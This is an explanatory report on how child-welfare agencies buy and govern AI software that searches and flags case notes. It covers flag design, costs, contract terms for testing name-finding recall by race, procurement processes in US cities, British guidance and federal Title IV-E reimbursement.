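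| Workers | Worker safety concerns |
| Children | Sleep safety; mentions of an unsafe child; no private child interviews; placement disruption; pre-incident behaviours; child on medication |
| Parents | Domestic violence with an order of protection; domestic violence without one; no service planning; Spanish language needs; deafness or hearing loss; blindness or vision loss |

The items in the parents' row do not necessarily benefit parents. An interpreter may be for a deaf child. A domestic violence flag may lead the agency to help an abused mother get a court order, or to treat the violence as a reason to remove her children.

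"Family non-engagement" is the hardest flag to classify. It can help a manager notice that a case is stuck. But Saxena and colleagues report that the state they studied used to send all parents to the same set of services, whatever their circumstances. They warn that a parent who refuses or disagrees may be recorded as uncooperative, which at least one established risk assessment treats as a significant predictor of danger. The flag could apply to a parent who sees no point in another class as well as to one who has disappeared.

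Parents' lawyers would draw up a different list. It might include every case where the agency cancelled a visit, or where a parent has waited months for a court-ordered class while the 15-month clock runs. Saxena and colleagues found a caseworker who put personal comfort ahead of joint supervised visits, which frustrated the parents. The researchers learned of this only because a colleague from another team had written it down. Software could also search for such notes if a customer asked for that.

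An agency would probably reply that the managers' flags also protect families. A 30-day gap may mean that nobody has seen the child for a month, and duplicate notes may mean that a worker copied notes from an old visit instead of making a new visit. This reply is good for gaps and duplicates but weaker for short notes, because two lines can be an adequate record of a phone call.

The agency could add that a flag only prompts someone to read the file and that, as Elisco points out, the software also searches for strengths. Katy Collins of Allegheny County told Government Technology that the ultimate goal was to serve families better.

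The Illinois slides come from Augintel and a private provider, Lutheran Child and Family Services, and do not show who chose the seventeen topics. The slides include an offer of custom analysis for agencies, so a department that wanted to track its own cancelled visits could presumably ask for that.

Defenders of the software can also say that paper-based practice reflects values. A supervisor who reads a sample of files has priorities and may never have written them down, whereas a flag has a name that people can argue about. However, a flag can apply the same priority to every case in the state on the day it goes live, far beyond the one team that a supervisor's habits affect. An agency therefore has more reason to discuss a flag before buying the software.

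### Tools from somewhere else

Saxena and colleagues also caution agencies against algorithmic systems that a company developed in one jurisdiction and sells in others. Their argument implies that a tool built without regard to local rules, resources and habits will misrepresent local cases, but one that fully accounts for them will fit only the place it came from. They use Selbst and colleagues' term "portability trap" for the failure to see that a tool designed for one setting may mislead or do harm in another.

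One Midwestern state refers every parent to a fixed set of services that includes alcohol and drug services, so a note mentioning that referral is almost no evidence that the parent drinks. In a county that refers only parents with a suspected problem, the same note is strong evidence. A flag developed in such a county could mark sober parents throughout the Midwestern state. Structured records can cause similar trouble. The ACLU auditors point out that a Colorado tool similar to Allegheny's draws on a state benefits database that has had systematic errors for decades.

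Vendors can adapt their products to local vocabulary, as Augintel did with Illinois's terms and acronyms. Local practice is harder to account for, because a caseworker may never think to mention, for example, that every parent gets the same referral. An agency could find many of these problems before buying by testing the software on a few hundred of its own notes that experienced staff had already read and labelled. The risk also varies by function. A keyword search for "crib" works the same way in Illinois and Hawaii, but a flag for non-engagement depends on what each agency expects parents to do.

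### What else the money could buy

Money that an agency spends on software is not available for caseworkers, rent or treatment. This is true of any purchase, but it is more pressing here because of what Saxena and colleagues found in the notes. Caseworkers could often deal with sudden problems, such as a family conflict or a child's medical needs, but had little effect on unstable work and poor housing, which affected most families. Software may find forty mentions of eviction, but the agency may have no means to meet that need. Moon and colleagues similarly argue that accurate predictive tools do not create good foster homes or housing where these are scarce.

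Saxena argues that agencies turn to algorithms because they have very limited resources, heavy workloads and high staff turnover, and because they hope to cut costs. Moon and colleagues think the same austerity that led governments to adopt risk models is now leading them to adopt language models, and worry that governments could use the new tools to justify further cuts. As evidence, they cite pilot projects at the US Department of Homeland Security that are meant to improve public services with fewer resources. They find similar rhetoric in the Canadian government's announcement of its partnership with Cohere, a developer of language models.

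The best reply is that software may cost little compared with staff. Suppose an agency has 100 caseworkers with 25 cases each, a caseload within the range StateScoop reported for Washington County, Pennsylvania. The software costs $200,000 a year, and a caseworker costs $100,000 with benefits and overheads. For the same money, the agency could hire two more caseworkers, which would reduce the average caseload from 25 to about 24.5. Two full-time workers provide 80 hours a week, so the software would match them if it saved each of the 100 existing workers 48 minutes a week. Elisco claims it saves five hours, so the software could be worth buying even if the true saving were a sixth of that.

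These prices are invented, and an agency would need the real contract price and a measured saving before it relied on this calculation. A federal match also makes the software cheaper for the county than for taxpayers as a whole. Families need more than saved hours. An extra caseworker can drive a child to see her mother, and $200,000 would pay one month's rent of $1,000 for 200 families facing eviction. The 48 minutes help a family only if the worker uses them for something useful to that family.

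### Limit the tools or refuse them

Critics who agree on most of this still disagree about what agencies should do. Saxena and colleagues themselves use language software on case notes. They recommend studying notes "upstream", as evidence of how an agency works and treats families. They caution against "downstream" uses, such as predicting maltreatment, because turning notes into numbers removes the context. For example, a caseworker may mention that a child is being bullied at school only because it was worth recording that day. The notes have other defects, including caseworkers' choices about what to leave out. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) also describes these defects, and a later section examines them.

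Moon and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2023 paper, would allow more. They accept language models that help workers notice gaps in their own work, as long as people keep the authority to decide. They want models that can run locally, early involvement for practitioners and the people affected, and a requirement that developers justify the tool's impact and any harm it causes. They also warn that restrictive contracts can make it hard for staff to learn how a model works. By these standards, a search function might well be acceptable, but a statewide list of families who fail to engage would probably need much more justification.

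The ACLU auditors go further and question whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They call child welfare the "family regulation system", a name critics use because they believe the system punishes poor families instead of supporting them. According to research the auditors cite, more than half of Black children in the United States will go through an investigation by age 18. They point to changes that need no new software, such as better hiring and training, reforms to state law and a different relationship between agencies and communities.

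Their audit concerns risk scores, but the argument extends easily to search. If an agency already intervenes in too many families, a quicker way to find old allegations gives it more grounds to intervene, and more accurate software may make this worse. People who think agencies fail mainly because they miss information have good reason to want better search and to argue over the flags, but a better list of flags will not win over people who think investigations do more harm than good. Refusing the software, however, does not get rid of the notes or the investigations, and a worker who needs an aunt's phone number late at night still has to find it.

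## Why reformers look to the terms of purchase

Some reformers accept that agencies will keep buying this software and want to use the terms of purchase to protect families. As conditions of the sale, a county can require test results from the vendor, forbid it to reuse the county's notes and reserve a right to audit, all without a new law. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, call procurement "the first line of defense" and argue that states can tighten it under powers they already have.

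Their case depends heavily on timing. A vendor has a reason to answer questions before a contract is signed, because it wants the business, but changing the main terms afterwards is slow and expensive. Kim and Kesari report an average length of seven years for a set of more than 600 state AI contracts, so a state that does not ask for error rates in 2026 may not get another good chance until 2033. Vendors also sell to many governments, so a term that one buyer wins is easier for the next to request.

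Reformers' main cautionary example is Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency signed a $47 million contract in 2013 for MiDAS, a system for detecting benefit fraud. Over two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. The contract had no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits, which Kim and Kesari think could have exposed the problem early. They put the error rate at 93 per cent, so an auditor who checked even twenty accusations would probably have noticed. Errors in a case-note tool are harder to catch because people protest when they are accused of fraud, but nobody appeals when a search misses a relative.

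### From diagnosis to templates

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, compiled the more than 600 contracts behind the seven-year average. EPIC's own study, *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), found that agencies buy AI through the same process as elevators and printers, although AI can take over decisions that officials used to make. Fergusson called for real oversight of any automated tool an agency intends to rely on, and grouped the dangers under privacy, accuracy and the loss of public accountability. Vendors often use trade-secret law and contract terms to withhold information an agency would need to correct a mistake. Subcontractors are another risk. In Ohio, an employee of a Deloitte subcontractor took money to remove fraud flags from unemployment claims, and could still open applications after losing her job.

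Since then, reformers have produced documents that purchasing officers can use. San José, California, had found vendors hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. In November 2023, the city brought together about 50 agencies with the same complaint. The resulting GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members across 900 agencies by June 2026. Vendors may not sit on its procurement committee. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) identified two of the coalition's templates as critical to reform: a FactSheet that vendors fill in and a set of standard contract terms. Someone who worked for San José co-wrote that assessment.

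Few contracts contain such terms. In their own research, Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from a separate set of 215 contracts in Utah, California and Florida, and classed 2.4 per cent as dealing with fairness or accountability. That percentage overstates the shortage, since a contract may need only one or two such provisions, but it amounts to about 90 provisions, so at most about four in ten of the contracts had even one.

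The software has changed too. Fergusson listed four common uses of government AI that affect decisions about people: risk scoring, eligibility screening, fraud detection and predictive policing. The list did not include searching and summarising notes, and agencies that buy case-note tools have to adapt forms designed for other products.

### What the vendor discloses

In the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a vendor describes the system's training and test data, its performance figures and the conditions in which it works badly. The vendor also lists known biases and likely errors, such as hallucinations, and tells the agency whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or its effect on different groups.

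The question about settings is especially useful for topic flags. The vendor has to describe every option a customer can change, along with the default, so an agency can learn whether it may choose between a sensitive flag and a strict one. Another question is about updates and whether customers can stay on the current model. An agency that tested a summary tool in March needs to know whether its staff will still be using the same model in June.

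However, the vendor does not have to report how the product performs on the buyer's own notes. Software that finds names well in newspaper articles may do badly on case notes full of abbreviations like "MGM" (maternal grandmother). The form also has no question about who chose the topics the software looks for.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. It concludes that the form is too weak to serve as a risk assessment on its own but can help open a conversation between buyer and seller. For a case-note tool, that conversation should probably begin with the two missing questions.

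### How much scrutiny a tool gets

The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) is a template for reviewing a product before an agency buys it. An official rates the risk mainly by how hard it is for affected people to opt out and how much harm the system could do. The harm depends on the type of output, the amount of human oversight, the area of life involved, and how lasting and reversible the effects are. For a riskier product, the department completes an impact assessment and the vendor completes a FactSheet. If the public has a particular interest in the system, the official also seeks out the people it would affect.

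A case-note tool is hard to place on this scale. A parent under investigation cannot stop the agency from searching her file, and losing a child is among the most severe harms. Yet the tool only retrieves text, and a worker makes the decision. An official who gives most weight to human oversight could reasonably rate it as low or medium risk. Field and colleagues' example of the missed relative is a good argument for rating it higher.

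Simple rule-based systems, such as a flag that goes off whenever "crib" appears near "no", may also escape review under the handbook. But a manager sees the same flag against Kayla's mother whether a rule or a trained model produced it, so an agency would do better to base the exemption on how staff use the output.

A new version of a product can trigger a new review, which is important now that vendors are adding generative summaries to search tools. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* separates two decisions that buyers easily merge. Officials decide whether to use AI for the task at all before procurement, then decide during procurement whether a particular vendor's system is acceptable. The first stage is a natural time to compare buying the software with hiring another caseworker.

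These reviews do not have to delay every purchase. San José approves low-risk requests without a full assessment. Kim and Kesari note that the city's privacy office does the reviews without a dedicated budget line.

### A clause for a name-finder

The GovAI Coalition also offers a Vendor Agreement, which contains standard terms for a contract. The plan for it had eleven headings, among them performance, bias, incident response and auditing. An agency has to turn headings like these into terms that fit the product. For software that finds relatives in case notes, a clause might read:

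> Before acceptance and after every model update, the supplier will run the product on at least 1,000 case notes that the agency has chosen and labelled. The supplier will report recall and precision for people's names, separately for each racial group with at least 400 names in the sample. If recall is below 95 per cent for any group, or differs by more than 3 percentage points between any two groups, the agency may withhold payment until the product passes a retest.

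Recall by race is worth demanding because Field and colleagues found that all four of their name-finding tools did worse on the names of Black clients. Precision, the share of items on the tool's list that really are names, is also worth demanding because a vendor could otherwise achieve perfect recall by listing every word in the notes.

Testing 400 names from each group limits the effect of chance. Suppose the tool really finds 95 per cent of names in both groups. With 400 names from each, the measured gap will usually be within 3 points. With 100 from each, a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance, and the agency could not tell whether the tool was biased. The notes should come from many different cases, because repetitions of the same difficult name are not separate tests.

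If labelling a note takes three minutes, 1,000 notes take 50 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a large agency but a serious burden for a county with six caseworkers, though several small counties could share it.

Race is a harder problem because the agency can look up a client's recorded race, but not that of an aunt named only in a note, and she is the person the worker most needs to find. The agency could use the child's race instead. That will be wrong for some families, but it is better than leaving relatives whose race is unrecorded out of the test.

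A name test also doesn't measure the quality of summaries, since a summary can include every name and still omit the mother's night shifts. Staff could compare 200 summaries with the original notes and count hallucinations and important omissions. They would first have to agree on which omissions are important, and that discussion would reveal some of the values that critics say agencies adopt without noticing.

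Buyers can ask for too much. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even a strict contract "is not a failsafe". The 95 per cent threshold is probably achievable for full names, because one free program found more than 97 per cent of them in Field and colleagues' test. First names alone may need a lower threshold.

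### Reuse, audit and repair

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) contains sample terms for criminal-justice agencies, whose files also describe people who did not choose to be in them. One term requires the vendor to certify that it will not train models on agency or community data without explicit written consent. Augintel trained its model on about 120 million case notes. A vendor bound by this term would need written consent before adding a new customer's notes to such a collection. However, the term does not specify whose consent is required, so an agency might sign for everyone in its files without asking any of the parents.

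If the agency allows any sharing, the vendor must anonymise the data by an accepted method. One example is k-anonymity, which makes each person's listed details identical to those of at least k − 1 others. It works reasonably well for a table of ages and postcodes but poorly for prose. A neighbour might recognise Kayla's family from the funeral, the night shifts and the mattress even after software had removed all the names. The name-finding software might also miss "Ruby". For most agencies, it is safer to require that the notes stay on systems they control.

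The council's terms give the agency a right to audit the vendor's data practices. A contract for a case-note tool needs a broader right that covers the tool's performance and allows outside audits. The ACLU auditors could retrain Allegheny's risk model because the county gave them its weights, but a county that licenses a commercial product may not have the weights. Kim and Kesari cite an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, claiming it was a vendor's trade secret. A better contract would let an independent auditor examine the system in confidence and publish the findings.

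Incident clauses deal with faults that appear after launch. Suppose an update stops the software from recognising "MGM" as a grandmother, and the vendor notices six weeks later. A clause that covers only data breaches would not apply, because no data was stolen. The vendor should have to report the fault to every customer and keep logs of the affected searches. Staff could then review cases in which a child was placed with strangers during those six weeks.

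Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal", which would give the agency back some of its bargaining power.

### Public inventories

Families and their lawyers can't challenge a tool they don't know about. Under the GovAI handbook, an agency lists each approved system in a public inventory, with its impact assessment and FactSheet. Departments add yearly figures on data use and effectiveness, and the public can comment.

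The federal government already publishes entries of this kind. One of them, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes a tool for the office that looks after unaccompanied migrant children. The tool turns the written notices of concern that the office receives about children into structured fields and recommends which notices staff should read first. An outsider can learn from the entry that the tool uses commercial language models, that developers wrote the prompts with made-up notices, and that users then tested the tool on real ones. The entry also gives the contract number.

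Other answers are much less helpful. The department put "N/A" for whether it had access to the tool's code. The privacy assessment was still under way, and the data was only partly documented. The entry dates from the development stage, so some of these gaps may have been temporary. A lawyer or journalist could still use the entry to work out what to request. Most parents don't have that much information when a county searches their notes.

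### What binds an American agency

Most of these instruments bind nobody until an agency adopts them or writes them into a contract. The federal rules on AI are mandatory only for federal agencies, so a county that buys a case-note tool does not have to follow them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) note in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that the Trump administration revoked the Biden-era memo on federal AI use. Its replacement, M-25-21, governs how federal agencies use AI, and a companion memo, M-25-22, covers how they buy it. Kim and Kesari recommend M-25-21 to states as a template.

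A federal contract clause proposed in 2026 would cover all AI that contractors use to carry out a federal contract, including systems from companies further down the supply chain, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The clause was still a proposal in April 2026. Even if the government adopts it, it would not normally cover a county's own contract with a vendor. The county might benefit indirectly if a vendor with federal customers changed its product for all its customers.

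Some states have gone further. Kim and Kesari cite Colorado, where the AI Act requires reasonable care with high-risk systems and the state technology office reviews every proposed use of generative AI. California has published purchasing rules for generative AI. None of these measures is specifically about software that reads case notes. A vendor could argue that a search function is not high-risk because a person makes every decision. Rules for state departments may also not apply to the counties that run child welfare in much of the country.

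The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* shows how a local government can put the advice into practice. It has standard provisions for AI systems, a FactSheet template and guidance on changes to the technology after the contract is awarded. Confidentiality and civil-rights law apply to what any agency does with a family's notes, whatever the contract says, but a good contract can give the agency the evidence it needs to comply.

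### What binds a British council

On 20 November 2026 the British government published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), produced jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. The guidance applies to England and is mainly for local authorities, with a separate quick guide for practitioners. The Department of Health and Social Care says it covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and presents it as a "single national reference point". It is non-statutory, so a council does not break the law merely by departing from it, but councils must still obey data protection and equality law, which also apply to transcription tools.

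Councils had good reason to want a single reference point. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examined 16 pieces of guidance and legislation on buying AI from the years before the 2024 change of government. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*, the Institute found that these documents were not clear enough about how to apply fairness or define public benefit. A council that followed all 16 might therefore not know whether a gap in recall between two groups was acceptable.

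The Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023, updated February 2025) is for central government bodies, not councils. Its wording is mild even for them. Purchasing teams "may wish to require suppliers to declare" their use of AI (quoted in Local Government Lawyer). For Welsh buyers, Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* starts with the organisation's needs, then covers whether it has the right people and whether its data are ready. The advice is sensible, but a council that wants a vendor to follow any of it has to put it in the contract.

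### Building instead of buying

An agency can avoid some of these negotiations by building its own tool, often with a university. Brian Perron and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried this in a study published in 2019. Expert reviewers read 2,956 investigation summaries from a state child welfare agency and marked whether the caseworker had observed a substance-related problem. Models trained on the marked summaries were more than 90 per cent accurate.

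That accuracy is good enough to estimate how common such problems are across a state, but less reassuring for an individual parent, since up to one summary in ten could carry the wrong label. The main advantage is that the agency and its researchers can set the definition themselves. They would have to decide, for instance, whether Kayla's mother, who quit drinking in March, still has a substance-related problem. An agency that buys a vendor's software may never find out how the vendor answered that question.

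The labelling is slow. At three minutes each, 2,956 summaries take nearly 150 hours to read once for one topic, and the Illinois list has seventeen topics. Newer language models need fewer labelled examples for training, but an agency still needs labelled notes to test them. The agency also needs someone to maintain the tool after the grant ends or the researcher moves on.

Many public bodies do not employ anyone who can build AI. Johnson and colleagues interviewed staff in seven US cities and found that five could not develop their own. The sample leaned towards large cities, so small counties are probably even less able to do so.

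Tools for simpler tasks are more realistic. Staff at Peterborough's council in England built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that the assistant has answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours. It gives guidance to staff, which is much easier than making sense of ten years of notes about a family.

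Councils could also share the work. MHCLG's *Introducing Local AI* (2026) announced that a team in the British local government ministry will create reusable tools with councils. For councils that develop their own analytics in children's social care, the UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) has chapters on co-design, data quality, bias and testing. It also covers procurement, because a council that builds a tool usually still buys parts of it. The federal triage tool for notices of concern, for example, runs commercial models on a Palantir platform.

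Working with a university does not end disputes about values either. Academic researchers built Allegheny's risk model, but the ACLU auditors still objected to many of their choices.

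## Who decides what is bought, and on what terms

Contract terms can protect families only if someone in the agency has the chance to ask for them and the authority to reject the product. The best evidence on whether that happens comes from Johnson and colleagues' interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The employees described vendors that withheld basic information and purchases that no one reviewed. But one city refused to buy from a vendor that would not answer its questions, because city policy backed the official who asked.

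In interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers asked employees to describe how their city would buy an AI product. They then checked the answers against purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They defined AI broadly, so the study covers licence-plate readers and school-bus routing as well as chatbots. None of the examples they describe is a tool for searching case notes.

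The sample is small and not representative. The researchers began with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. Ten of the 19 employees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents, and only three for cities with fewer than 200,000. Most worked in technology, innovation or purchasing. The researchers did not interview vendors or residents. They studied city governments, whereas states and counties run child welfare.

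These limits probably make the findings too optimistic for a small county, which is less likely to have a privacy officer or a lawyer who knows software. However, the interviews took place more than two years ago, when several cities were doing their first AI risk assessments and the GovAI Coalition's templates had just come out.

### The formal purchase

The employees tended to describe about six steps in a purchase made through open competition. The table applies their accounts to a county that wants software to search its case notes, though no city's process matched it exactly.

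| Step | Who can ask about harm | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan the purchase | The department that wants the tool, and IT or privacy staff if they hear about it | The department's managers |
| Publish an RFP | Whoever writes the questions | Vendors, by not bidding or not answering |
| Score the proposals | The scoring panel | The panel, by choosing someone else |
| Sign a contract | Lawyers, purchasing specialists and, in some places, elected members | Either side, and elected members where they must approve contracts |
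| Put the tool to use | Caseworkers who see its errors | Managers, though the county may still owe the full price |
| Monitor it | Anyone with time and access to the results | Whoever decides on renewal |

The table does not list parents or children. In the seven cities, the public could take part mainly where the city council had to vote on a contract or where a surveillance law required community oversight.

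A panel can score vendors only on the criteria on its list, and one question about harm may not count for much, even if the scoring looks rigorous. One purchasing specialist showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten employees had each scored the vendors from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The panel then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. Suppose a county uses eight equally weighted criteria, and one is how well the tool finds relatives' names. A vendor that leaves the answer blank scores 1 instead of 15 and loses 14 of a possible 120 points. A better project plan and a lower price could easily make up the difference. A county that cares about the answer should require one before a vendor can compete.

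IT staff usually review the product too, and in many cities theirs was the only review that applied to AI. They typically checked whether the software was secure, easy to use, easy to set up and compatible with the city's other systems. They usually did not check whether it worked, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that someone has programmed it correctly. For example, a tool for finding relatives' names could pass all four checks even if it missed one aunt in five.

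The cities also differed in whether IT staff could stop a purchase. In one, every employee had to "open a ticket" for a review before buying new software. In another, departments such as the police and the public schools had long been free to buy technology without consulting IT. If a county's human-services department has the same freedom, even an excellent county AI policy may have no effect on the people who search case notes.

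Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product, so staff committed their city before they could see how the tool behaved, and they seldom renegotiated afterwards. After harms came to light, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Having to sign first is a good reason for a clause that ties payment to a test on the agency's own notes, so that the county can test the tool after signing without paying for it if it fails.

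### Ways around the formal purchase

Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments usually get AI outside the formal purchasing process. This is an informed impression, since they did not count purchases, and it covers cheap subscriptions as well as large systems. The other routes still matter because most proposed reforms, including better RFP questions and contract terms, concern formal purchases.

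One city's director of procurement said that cost thresholds, below which staff can use a government purchasing card, are a way to "triage risk" by dollar value. This makes much less sense for software than for furniture, where a bad purchase usually loses the city only about what it paid. A transcription subscription may cost less than $80 a month and still record a mother's account of being beaten. In some cities, an employee could start using such a tool without telling anyone, and one IT director said he had little oversight of what departments bought below a five-figure limit.

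Staff can use free tools without any review. The same director recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and the vendor could have used residents' information to improve its models. A caseworker with 25 cases could do the same after a long home visit. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court case and an order banning AI followed, according to a news report cited by Johnson and colleagues.

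A gift is harder for an agency to refuse than a sales offer, and it can lead to a sale. Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. In child welfare, the foundation Casey Family Programs paid for Florida's child protection investigators to learn a risk-scoring system from Eckerd, a non-profit based in the state. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that the state then paid Eckerd to train its other lead agencies. The investigators already knew the system, which must have made it harder for a rival to compete. One city in the seven-city study deals with this by sending anything that involves a company, including donations, through central review.

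An agency that piggybacks on another agency's contract skips the competition and often the negotiation too. If the first buyer never asked for error rates, the second is unlikely to get them. Before joining, the second buyer can at least ask the vendor to sign an addendum, while the vendor still wants the sale.

Vendors can also add AI to software an agency already has, so there is no new purchase to review. In at least five interviews, employees described AI features they struggled to turn off because the features were part of software the city needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was "uncomfortable with their AI notetaker". A city can hold meetings another way, but a child welfare agency cannot stop using the system that holds its court dates just because the latest version also writes summaries. Its contract for that system should therefore let it refuse new AI features.

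An agency can buy even a large pilot without competitive bidding. The Texas Tribune (2014) reported that Texas's child protection department signed a $452,000 no-bid contract for a pilot to help it track families under investigation. The top lawyer at a sister agency had urged the vendor, 21 Century Technologies, to contact the department. The state later cancelled the contract.

These routes are more open to some kinds of case-note software than to others. A search tool has to connect to the agency's case system and read confidential files, so technical staff will almost certainly know about it. But a caseworker can install a transcription tool on a phone in a few minutes. The weakest checks therefore apply to the software that writes the notes, and its hallucinations go straight into the record that every later tool will search.

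Three of the seven cities had responded with an AI review separate from procurement that also covers free and cheap tools. An employee describes the product, and specialists decide whether it needs a quick look or a full assessment. One reviewer said that low-risk requests could go through the next day. The review works only if staff know about it, and central staff cannot always tell what their colleagues are using. One employee said that their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

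### What happens when buyers ask

One vendor of autonomous drones was open about the conditions in which its drones worked badly, and the city wrote its rules to keep them out of those places. Disclosure is supposed to work this way, but the researchers heard many more stories of vendors that refused to answer.

Vendors often cited intellectual property when they declined to answer questions in an RFP or to complete a FactSheet. Three employees asked for accuracy figures by demographic group and did not get them. Two could not find out whether the vendor would train its models on city data, and three described vendors that would not let the city opt out. These numbers are too small to estimate how often vendors refuse such requests.

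A vendor that refuses to answer a buyer's question may be hiding a bad result, or may never have measured what the buyer wants to know. Asking which would be useful, because a vendor that has not measured it can agree to a test. The vendors that did report accuracy used their own private datasets, so buyers could not compare products. A county can get the missing measurements and compare products by testing every bidder on the same thousand notes from its own files.

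Buyers also failed to ask about accuracy. One city bought a chatbot service without considering hallucinations, and an employee said the risk of inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Staff who did get figures weren't always sure how to judge them. A privacy specialist in a large city wondered how she would know whether a reported number was good. For a tool that searches case notes, she could compare its results with what staff find now. If caseworkers who search by hand find 70 per cent of the relatives mentioned in a file, a tool with 90 per cent recall is a clear improvement, even though it misses one in ten.

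The city that declined to buy had between 200,000 and 500,000 residents, and its council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review before any purchase. A vendor told the IT director, whom the study calls Rebecca, that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under the policy, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers found similar problems but could not decide the outcome, and many of the purchases went ahead.

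This is only one purchase, and Rebecca's city may have had other vendors to choose from, but her case is still useful to compare with those of the other reviewers. Her questions were no better than theirs, but she had a rule from elected politicians that set out what would happen if nobody answered them. Such a rule also protects the official, because a director eager to buy will find it harder to blame her for the delay.

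Vendors often provided no evaluation of a tool once it was in use. The vendor of one city's gunshot detection system supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them, so staff devised their own measures. Four of the employees said they evaluated products themselves, while seven thought monitoring was the vendor's job. Those seven have a fair point about workload, but a vendor has little reason to publish bad results about its own product.

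An agency could do a basic check of case-note software without the vendor's help. Staff would read a sample of complete files, list every relative they found and compare their list with the tool's. An average file in the county that Field and colleagues studied would take about an hour to read, so a check of 50 families would take little more than a week of one person's time. The main obstacle is probably keeping that week free of more urgent work.

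Johnson and colleagues doubt that governments can get vendors to act responsibly through purchasing power alone. Several employees thought the law should require vendors to disclose basic facts, such as how they will use residents' data. That seems right, particularly for small counties, because a county with six caseworkers has very little leverage over a vendor, while a large state can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

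### The federal share of the price

Federal reimbursement gives child welfare agencies a financial reason to buy software, regardless of how well it works. Elisco told Congress that federal foster care funding under Title IV-E would cover half the cost of Augintel. By law, the federal government repays half of a state's allowable administrative costs, so the saving depends on how much of the bill is allowable.

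How much a state can claim from the federal government for child welfare software depends on federal rules for information systems. In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services replaced its rules for the old SACWIS systems with rules for a Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System (CCWIS), which a state can assemble from separate parts. If software counts as part of a CCWIS, the state can generally claim half of the software's child welfare cost, even though many of the children served do not qualify for Title IV-E. To count, the software must support the child welfare programme, must not duplicate another part of the system, and must be used by all the workers responsible for that area of work. Otherwise, the state can claim only for the share of the cost that relates to eligible children.

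If a licence costs $300,000 a year and the full cost is allowable, the federal government and the agency pay $150,000 each. If the software falls outside the CCWIS and 40 per cent of the cost relates to eligible children, the agency can claim back half of $120,000. It then pays $240,000, and the federal share is 20 per cent instead of 50. A director who budgeted from the vendor's figure alone would be $90,000 short.

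The match can also make a poor purchase look good. Suppose the software saves staff time worth $200,000 a year. With the full match, the agency pays $150,000 and comes out $50,000 ahead, but taxpayers as a whole pay $300,000 and lose $100,000. The agency's director is not doing anything wrong, since her job is to get the most for her own budget.

How the match affects the choice between software and other spending depends on whether the other spending is matched too. If help with rent gets no match, $150,000 of the agency's money buys either $300,000 of software or $150,000 of rent. But Title IV-E also repays part of the cost of much of caseworkers' work. In the earlier example of an agency with 100 caseworkers, a $200,000 licence had to save each of them 48 minutes a week to be worth as much as hiring two more. If the licence gets a 50 per cent match and salaries get none, it has to save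 only 24 minutes. If both get the same match, it still has to save 48. A vendor that advertises the match without mentioning that salaries may be matched too makes its product look better against new staff than it is.

The rule that all relevant workers must use the software has the sensible purpose of stopping a state from paying for two systems that do the same job. But it also gives an agency a financial reason to introduce a tool to all those workers at once. A cautious agency might prefer to leave some offices without it for a year and compare the results.

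Saxena and colleagues argue that federal efforts to improve child welfare data systems made it easier for technology start-ups to pitch algorithms to agencies. A small company could hardly bid to replace a state's whole case system, but it can sell one component of a system made of separate parts. This is good for competition, though it also gives agencies more products to assess.

In November 2025 President Trump added political encouragement with an executive order, "Fostering the Future for American Children and Families". Elisco cited the order in his testimony and said that states now needed "encouragement, funding and the elimination of red tape". An executive order instructs federal departments, but it cannot make a county buy anything or provide money that Congress has not approved. The order will influence counties mainly through the Department of Health and Human Services, which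 runs Title IV-E and writes the CCWIS rules.

Elisco did not explain which red tape he meant. Slow federal approval of a $300,000 purchase is a reasonable target. A vendor may also see a review of how many relatives the software misses as red tape, but an agency would be unwise to give up that review. The department could use the match to strengthen such reviews, for example by paying the full 50 per cent only if the state has tested the tool on its own notes and published the results. This condition would reach small counties that have no bargaining power.

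### Illinois buys a risk score

Before Illinois adopted Augintel, its child welfare department, DCFS, bought a very different product, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. Eckerd and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, mined the department's electronic files and gave each child named in a hotline allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury within two years. In Eckerd's full process, reviewers also coach investigators working on high-risk cases.

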